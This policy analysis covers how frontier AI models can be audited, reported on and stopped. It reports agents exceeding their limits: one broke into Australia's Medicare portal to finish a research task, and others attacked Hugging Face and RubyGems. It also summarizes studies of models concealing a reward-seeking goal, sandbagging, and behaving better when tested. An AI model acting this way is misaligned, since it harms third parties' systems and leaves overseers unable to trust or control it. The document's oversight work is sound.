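### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor or start running without authorization inside the company. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether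 its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator who is there for months can observe both. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all safety-relevant information itself, because some of it would help attackers or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at this material and publish their conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

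OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo and METR, on November 16. thezvi welcomed the evaluators as credible partners but argued that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo plans to examine four claims at OpenAI, none of which concerns whether the company can halt the model.

Safety audits could include a shutdown test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. The claim "We can halt every copy of this model within 30 minutes" would suit this method well, since one timed attempt could prove it false. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

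Evaluators learn less from the access a company promises them if its employees are afraid to talk. Soon after the pledges, OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help whatever the reason for the dismissals, because employees could then speak without guessing what is allowed.

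### Who can block a release

None of these auditors can block a release on its own authority.

| Arrangement | Must the developer take part? | Who receives the findings | What the auditor can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, if the bill passes | The company, officials and, after redactions, the public | Describe the failure in its report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Yes, if the bill passes | The same | Refer the danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model |
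| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The company, officials and, after redactions, the public | Describe the failure in its report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company | Tell the company |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if it signs | The company and the EU's AI Office | Report the results |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The company and, where the terms allow, the public | Publish its conclusions |

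Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

None of the arrangements in the table requires an American developer to get a favorable report before releasing a model, so a company can release first and read the auditor's criticism later. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants a stricter system in which qualified third parties test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency can block or pull a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He compares this to the inspections that aircraft must pass. It makes sense to separate the tester from the official who can block a release, because a company would put enormous pressure on a paid evaluator who could delay a product worth billions. But testers would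 then depend on the agency to act on what they found.

### Do auditors find hidden problems?

Some of the best evidence comes from exercises in which researchers plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it. The researchers know what they planted, so they can score the result.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. The researchers trained their model on documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those quirks. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because the documents claimed that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. It also exploited quirks that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for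 exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this goal.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal workings and getting it to reveal the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the goal.

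This result is encouraging for audits with good access, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for three successes out of four would be about 19% to 99%. The planted goal could also be traced to documents in the training data, which might not be true of a goal that arose by accident. Still, the difference between the teams' results is a good reason to give auditors more than chat access. The FRONTIER Act's access rule is probably broad enough to let an IVO demand training data, although a company might argue that the assessment didn't reasonably require it.

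Auditors did worse in a later exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that relied only on questions and answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising, but the first team found ways to mislead some of them too.

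A little extra training did work. After training on a single correct example of the task, the deceptive models performed to their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That may not be a problem for an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could become, because the ability matters whether or not the model concealed it. But auditors can use this method only if they can train a copy of the model.

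Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and that an audit catches 80% of those models and never flags a safe one. After a clean result, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. If half of the dangerous models that the audit would have caught recognize the test and behave well, the audit catches only 40%, and the chance after a clean result is about 6%. If all of them do, the chance stays at 10%, so a clean result provides no evidence of safety. A bad result is still useful evidence, because the evaluators saw the model misbehave. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reading records of the model's real work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

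### A drill for stopping

None of these exercises tested whether anyone could halt the model. That would take a different kind of audit, an unannounced shutdown drill.

The auditor would choose the time of the drill, and only one or two people at the company would know about it in advance. The auditor would plant a harmless sign of danger, such as an agent that tries to copy dummy files to a forbidden server, then record when staff noticed the agent, when somebody decided to stop the model and when the model actually stopped. These times should be recorded separately because each delay needs a different fix. If staff take four hours to notice the problem, the company needs better monitoring. If they notice it quickly but take four hours to decide what to do, somebody on the night shift needs more authority.

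The slowest shutdown drill is usually more informative than the average. If three drills take 20 minutes, 35 minutes and five hours, the average is about two hours, but a model that can do serious damage in three hours would have time to do it if a real shutdown took as long as the slowest drill.

The auditor would then look for copies that were still running, using cloud bills and records of chip use to get a count independent of the company's list, which might leave some copies out. If a company runs a model in 200 places and the shutdown command fails in four, an auditor who checks 20 places at random has only a 35% chance of finding a failure, and one who checks 100 has a 94% chance. To be sure of finding all four, the auditor would have to check everywhere, which software could do fairly cheaply if the company had kept good records. The auditor should also check again an hour later,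 in case a backup system has restarted the model.

The remaining measurement is how much disruption a shutdown would cause. Shutting down a popular model everywhere would harm the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, so the auditor would have to use partial tests. It could stop an unreleased model completely, since no customers depend on it. For a public model, it could stop the model in one data center at a quiet hour, count the services that failed and time their recovery. This test could understate the disruption from a full shutdown, because customers can switch to another data center when only one stops.

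An ordinary model will not resist a shutdown drill. To test what happens when a model does resist, the auditor could instruct one to keep itself running and let it try in a sealed environment. This test is imperfect because a model following instructions may try less hard, or less cleverly, than one with its own goal.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the two California laws require a drill like this. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, an applicant for an IVO license could include drills in its plan. The Under Secretary could also add drills to the minimum requirements for assessments, or order an extra assessment to check whether a company had fixed a faulty shutdown procedure. In Illinois, an auditor would have a clear reason to run a drill only if the company had promised a working shutdown in its framework.

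In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to running exercises for emergencies, including any that would require it to pause training or restrict access to a released model. The policy didn't require unannounced exercises, outside observers or published response times, so an exercise could have gone badly without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

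Financial law offers a better precedent. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years, and the staff who defend those systems don't know that the attack is a test. Banks have as much reason as AI companies to avoid service interruptions. Three years would be far too long for AI, though, so an AI company should probably repeat the drill with each major model.

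### Who pays, and who is qualified

In most of these arrangements, the audited company pays the auditor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", since evaluators need a workable way to fund themselves. Both the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 forbid making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

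An auditor's other business with the company it audits can matter more than the audit fee. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies have also had a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. AB 1405 might well disqualify Accenture from a covered audit of Anthropic, because it forbids business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. The FRONTIER Act's rule for yearly audits forbids only a financial interest, and a partnership may not count as one.

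METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to their models. This compromises its independence much less than a fee would, but a company that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw the access. A legal right of access would solve that problem for IVOs. A regulator could stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a fund to which all the companies contribute. If each of five companies contributed $20 million a year, the fund could employ 200 people at $500,000 each, or 40 per company.

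In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", referring to the METR team. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he compares them unfavorably with the large resident teams that examine big banks. Six people could still find a serious problem in the part of the company they have time to examine, but if they reported no problems in the rest, that would be very little evidence that there were none.

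Money alone wouldn't quickly fix this, because few people know how to test a frontier model and AI companies are competing to hire them. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting IVOs subcontract specialized work and by requiring a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their own willful misconduct. Without this protection, few organizations would risk judging a product that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the protection also removes a reason for IVOs to be careful, so keeping them careful would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

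The Act allows for the shortage by delaying a very large developer's duty to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. But if a single small IVO qualified, all of the roughly five companies in the top tier would face the deadline, even though that IVO might have room for only one of them.

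Shutdown drills would be easier to staff than searches for hidden goals. Staff would time the response, count the copies of the model still running and record which services failed. This is much closer to the ordinary work of accountants and security auditors, whose firms already employ many thousands of people. The drills would also need a few AI specialists to plant a convincing danger and handle a model that resists, but these specialists could move from one company to the next.

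## Can incident reporting get a harmful model stopped in time?

An incident report notifies an authority that a defined dangerous event has occurred. It can prompt someone to act against the model involved, for example by ordering the developer to suspend it, and it can help developers and regulators prevent similar incidents. Prevention may save more lives in the long run, but stopping the model requires action against it, and a report leads to such action only in fairly narrow circumstances.

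Incident reporting can help stop a harmful model only when the company has noticed the danger but left the model running. Suppose a company notices 20% of dangerous situations, as in the earlier example, and chooses to stop the model in 80% of those. If its switch never fails, it stops 16% of all dangerous situations. A law under which reports lead to timely government orders in half of the cases that the company noticed but let continue would raise the figure to 18%. Without the law, noticing twice as many situations would raise it from 16% to 32%. The example also overstates the benefit of reporting, because it assumes that a company unwilling to stop its model would still report it promptly.

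### What the laws require

The main reporting rules differ in how quickly the report must arrive and in what its recipient can do.

| Rule | What the developer must report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Interference with a shutdown; unintended conduct that causes mass death or damage; concealment from monitors; loss of control | When the company becomes aware of the incident | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Can order a suspension or shutdown |
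| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; some deception of the developer | When the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk |
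| California SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | When the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
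| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Code, when the developer learns that its model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | The Commission can ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall |

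A model that could do serious damage in six hours would do it before any of these deadlines. The longer deadlines suit dangers that develop slowly, such as stolen weights that thieves need weeks to use. Even then, the state offices in California and New York could only pass on the warning or rely on the attorney general to go to court.

When the countdown starts matters almost as much as how long it lasts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company might argue that it wasn't "aware" of an incident until it had finished investigating. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard leaves less room for this argument, because suspicion backed by enough facts starts the 72 hours. SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovery, although a California State Assembly analysis describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident. None of the five rules starts a fixed countdown at the incident, so a company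 that takes two months to notice a break-in can still report it on time.

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 cover internal use, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved it. The FRONTIER Act also requires large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The AI Kill Switch Act and the European law are unclear about internal models.

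None of the rules includes a general duty to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, though some of their reporting categories include near misses in practice. For example, if a thief copied a model's weights but was caught before using them, the developer would have to report the theft under the FRONTIER Act. In California, the developer would have to report it only if somebody was injured or killed.

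SB 53, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, also has an equivalence clause. According to the text in the legal database CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services can recognize federal reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then comply by following the federal rules, which need not require a report to California. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the state could lose its early warning. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports.

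### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026 (early morning on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The agent's task was harmless. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare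 portal of Services Australia, a government agency.

Without an account or password, the agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read internal program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

No customer was using the agent. It ran on an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI described the setting as "internal training and evaluation". Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would apply could depend on that vague phrase, because the Act's definition of an incident excludes "structured testing". That term might well include an evaluation, but it is a strange description of training. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion is much narrower. It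 covers only deception in evaluations designed to provoke it, so a test about skin medicines would not qualify.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while searching old records for other victims after the July attack on Hugging Face. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12.

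It told the government on September 10 by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Staff started checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

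Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to tell people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

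### How much time a deadline would have saved

OpenAI reported the breach by email 83 days after it happened, counting by Australian dates. It took 54 days to notice and document the breach, and another 29 to report it.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between August 12 and the email. A 15-day deadline would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the email. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15, saving 26 days. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it documented it, Services Australia would have heard almost eight weeks late. The agent's run was over by then, so the report could have helped the agency close the hole but could not have stopped the agent.

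Even after 29 days, OpenAI's account wasn't fully accurate. In the September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but it later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. This supports Kwon's new view, since waiting delayed the warning, which still needed correcting. A law could require a short first notice within a day or two and a fuller report later. SB 53 allows amended reports but doesn't require them.

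Who gets the report also matters. The two American bills would send it to officials in Washington, and neither reporting duty requires the developer to tell the victim. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must restrict access to people with a specific need to know. An official would probably decide that a hacked agency in an allied country qualifies, but a duty to notify the victim directly would be quicker and wouldn't depend on that judgment. The notice should also go to someone on duty. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for a day and a half, and a legal deadline for sending it wouldn't have shortened that delay.

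OpenAI has since tried to shorten the 54-day delay. It now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unauthorized way, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited the new system with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. If staff had received such an alarm in June and reacted quickly, they could have stopped the agent while it was still in the portal. The alarm would also have warned them before the July attack on Hugging Face, which is what led them to discover the June breach.

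### Do the existing rules reach events like these?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but that may not show that the European rules work. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the research organization Institute for Law & AI, argues that it was far from certain that OpenAI had a duty to report.

One problem is the definition of a "serious incident", which legislators wrote for AI systems with a particular purpose before they added the rules for general-purpose models. The only part that plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack is "serious harm to property", which lawyers appear to understand as damage to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, and their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that a model can be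 the attacker as well as the target, which seems right. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Code is voluntary.

The other problem is that the law generally applies to models on the European market. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, while the incident was under way. The definition includes incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, so LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for a report, which would also have to describe the internal model. If a similar attack involved only unreleased models, the company would have a much better argument for not reporting it.

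The Medicare breach seems to be such a case, because OpenAI's published account mentions only an internal model. LawAI suggests extending the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but a break-in at an Australian agency might not meet even that test. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident.

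California's SB 53 has a more basic gap, because it covers loss of control only when somebody dies or is injured. LawAI concludes that the law will therefore often miss an agent that escapes its sandbox and attacks another company. The Medicare breach, for example, injured nobody. That leaves the clause on models that deceive their developers, which requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can't judge that with confidence, and one that prefers not to report can usually find a reason to think the risk hasn't increased enough.

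The FRONTIER Act would do better, because it makes loss of control reportable even without an injury. But the text before the US House of Representatives doesn't define loss of control. An agent that breaks into a portal to finish its assigned task is out of control in the sense that nobody authorized the break-in, but its developer might reply that it could have halted the agent at any moment. The duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and LawAI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack met that threshold. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models, including smaller ones and ones still in training.

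### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has long learned from near misses. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, a TWA airliner descended too early on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

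The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and alerts the industry to hazards. NASA runs the system so that nobody has to confess to the FAA, the regulator that can take away a pilot's license. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

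AI companies similarly need to learn from one another. SB 53 lets state officials share incident reports with other parts of government, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI recommends that those developers receive confidential alerts and that companies report near misses. A model that found a flaw in one company's sandbox might well find the same flaw in another's, so a quick alert could prevent a repeat.

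The comparison is weaker in other ways. Hundreds of thousands of people can report to NASA, so a report from one pilot is hard to trace. Only about five companies are at the frontier, so removing a developer's name from a report would protect it very little. Its rivals could probably guess which model was involved. Pilots also often report their own mistakes because they want protection from punishment. At an AI company, managers decide whether to report, and they may have more to lose from a report than the engineer who noticed the problem.

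Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one flight can protect thousands of later ones. A lesson about an AI model may be out of date within months, though lessons about sandboxes and monitoring should last longer. In aviation, the crew and air traffic control handle an emergency, and the report comes afterwards. Near-miss reporting could work as well for AI as it does for aviation and still not help stop a model that is already doing harm.

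### Why companies don't report, and what might help

OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that had taken over a German wiki site earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports a different explanation from the company for its limited disclosure: AI companies still lacked a shared standard for disclosing misalignment. That is true, and it would explain hesitation over a borderline case, but it is a poor excuse for failing to tell people that the company's agents had interfered with their website. A company can recognize that kind of interference without a definition of misalignment. By October, OpenAI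 had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents.

LawAI would replace vague definitions with a list of events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Governor Newsom has ordered California agencies to recommend a new definition that covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Listing observable events would leave companies fewer excuses, but it could produce an enormous number of reports. If an agent got around a control in one run out of a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer. A sensible rule might require immediate notice when a model reaches someone else's systems and a periodic summary of attempts that the sandbox contained.

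A developer can be fined for hiding an incident only if someone finds out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that hid an incident for a year could owe up to $365 million. If it thought outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of discovering the incident, the expected fine would be at most $36.5 million, and it might prefer that risk to the scandal of disclosing the incident. Whistleblower protections raise the chance of discovery, and SB 53 already provides some. The FRONTIER Act would also let the public submit confidential reports, although the Under Secretary could choose not to review them.

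Fear of liability is harder to deal with, because a company that reports a break-in by its own agent may be giving prosecutors evidence against it. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws, and LawAI thinks American prosecutors should test whether similar incidents violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and shield companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation does for individuals.

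Protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents would probably bring in more reports, but it could also let a careless company escape punishment by reporting promptly. A safer rule would protect only companies that report on time, and only from the regulator's own fines. Victims could still sue, so companies would still have some reason to keep quiet. A regulator also can't promise that a company won't be prosecuted, so protection from criminal charges would need a separate law.

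None of these remedies helps if the company hasn't noticed the incident. A reporting duty can even make this worse, since a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. LawAI therefore wants to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This requirement might do more to stop harmful models than any change to the deadlines, because a company that detects an incident while it is happening can still interrupt it.

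Late detection is expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search old records, using about 7,000 specialized chips. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the inquiry that it had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. A smaller developer couldn't afford a search on OpenAI's scale, but it would have far fewer records to search. An alarm during the run would reduce the need for such a search.

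A law could also require a developer that detects an unauthorized intrusion to suspend the run at once, notify the victim and the regulator, and resume only after people outside the team had reviewed what happened. The model would then stop before any official had read the report. But the developer could comply only if it had a reliable way to suspend the run, and none of the reporting duties requires it to have one.

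## Can temporary emergency orders replace a standing switch?

An emergency order is a government instruction to suspend or restrict a particular model. The government makes the decision, but the company has to carry it out. The FRONTIER Act would let officials give such orders without requiring companies to be able to obey them. Senator Kennedy's bill would require companies to have that ability but let them decide when to use it. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let officials give the orders and require companies to be able to obey them.

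Of the five steps in stopping a model, an order mainly improves the decision and a switch mainly improves the halt. Suppose that when a company notices a danger, it decides to stop its model 80% of the time, but only half of its attempts succeed. It then stops the model in 40% of these cases. An order that made it try every time would raise this to 50%. A switch that worked 90% of the time would raise it to 72% without an order, and to 90% with one. The order matters more at a company that can halt its model easily but doesn't want to.

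### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act text before the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The power would cover every frontier developer, including one with no revenue, and would apply to development and internal use as well as released models. An order could apply only to certain people, uses or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing.

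The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to present its side and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. The order takes effect as soon as the department serves it and lasts at most 45 days.

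A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that states the facts behind it. If the department has published methods for assessing such a risk, the Secretary must apply them first. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. A suspension could therefore last 135 days before the first renewal.

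The developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the Secretary, since a company would find it very hard to prove that no catastrophe was coming. But the bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the judge is either the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose.

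Under these deadlines, if the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A Secretary who misses that deadline can't issue a final order, and can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. The rule prevents officials from issuing one temporary order after another, but it could also allow a dangerous model back into service because the final order was late.

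Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows, so it could lose its main product for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the case. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court immediately, which protects it better against a bad order in the first weeks, but the FRONTIER Act protects it better later because its orders expire.

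Violating an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the FRONTIER Act also makes a willful violation a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, which may worry an executive more than a fine the company pays. An order binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer defy it, which could include a cloud company that kept hosting the model. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

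Each order must include a timetable for compliance, but a company can't meet it without knowing where all the copies of its model are running. Fines or prison sentences wouldn't stop the copies it had missed.

### Before or after the harm

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act doesn't make officials wait for an incident, so the Secretary could act while a model was still helping a customer prepare an attack. But it has a stricter requirement for acting against a model that merely hides its actions from a monitor, because the Secretary would have to connect the hiding to a possible disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

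An emergency order may come too late even if the government can issue it before a catastrophe happens. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organizations, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom has an interest in a system built around verification, but its criticism seems right. A missing shutdown procedure isn't an imminent catastrophe, so the Secretary couldn't use an emergency order to make a company write one until the company needed it immediately.

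The European Union's AI Act already contains a power of this kind. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can make any resulting safety commitments binding. Developers normally get at least 10 working days to respond to a proposed measure, but the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

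The Commission's power concerns the European market, so a company could comply by blocking users in Europe while still running the model elsewhere, including in its own laboratory. The power would be much better suited to a product that was unsafe for customers than to an agent attacking other companies' systems from inside a test.

In Britain, an amendment reported in May 2026 proposed a last-resort power over AI workloads, the jobs that data centers run for AI developers. Officials could in principle use such a power to give orders to the data center instead of the developer. An order could then work even if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its software, but shutting down a shared data center might also interrupt unrelated services.

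American officials can also use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026.

| Power | When officials can use it | What they can stop | How long it lasts | Must companies be able to obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | After a covered incident | Covered systems, with unreleased models unclear | No fixed limit | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | When a catastrophe is present or impending | Development, release and internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No |
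| EU AI Act | When the Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Availability in the EU | No fixed limit | No |
| US export controls | When the Commerce Department requires a license | Exports, possibly including foreigners' access | Until the department lifts the control | No |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

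A letter of this kind imposes a license requirement immediately (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so the company had almost no time to prepare. Within hours, Anthropic had removed both models for everyone, including Americans. The models had been on sale for only a few days, but Anthropic said Fable 5 was already deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. If the company had 100 million foreign users and a quick check caught 99% of them, a million would still have had access, each a possible breach of the order. To do better, Anthropic would have had to cut off all users until they proved their nationality. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries, according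 to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so the company couldn't block only citizens of hostile countries.

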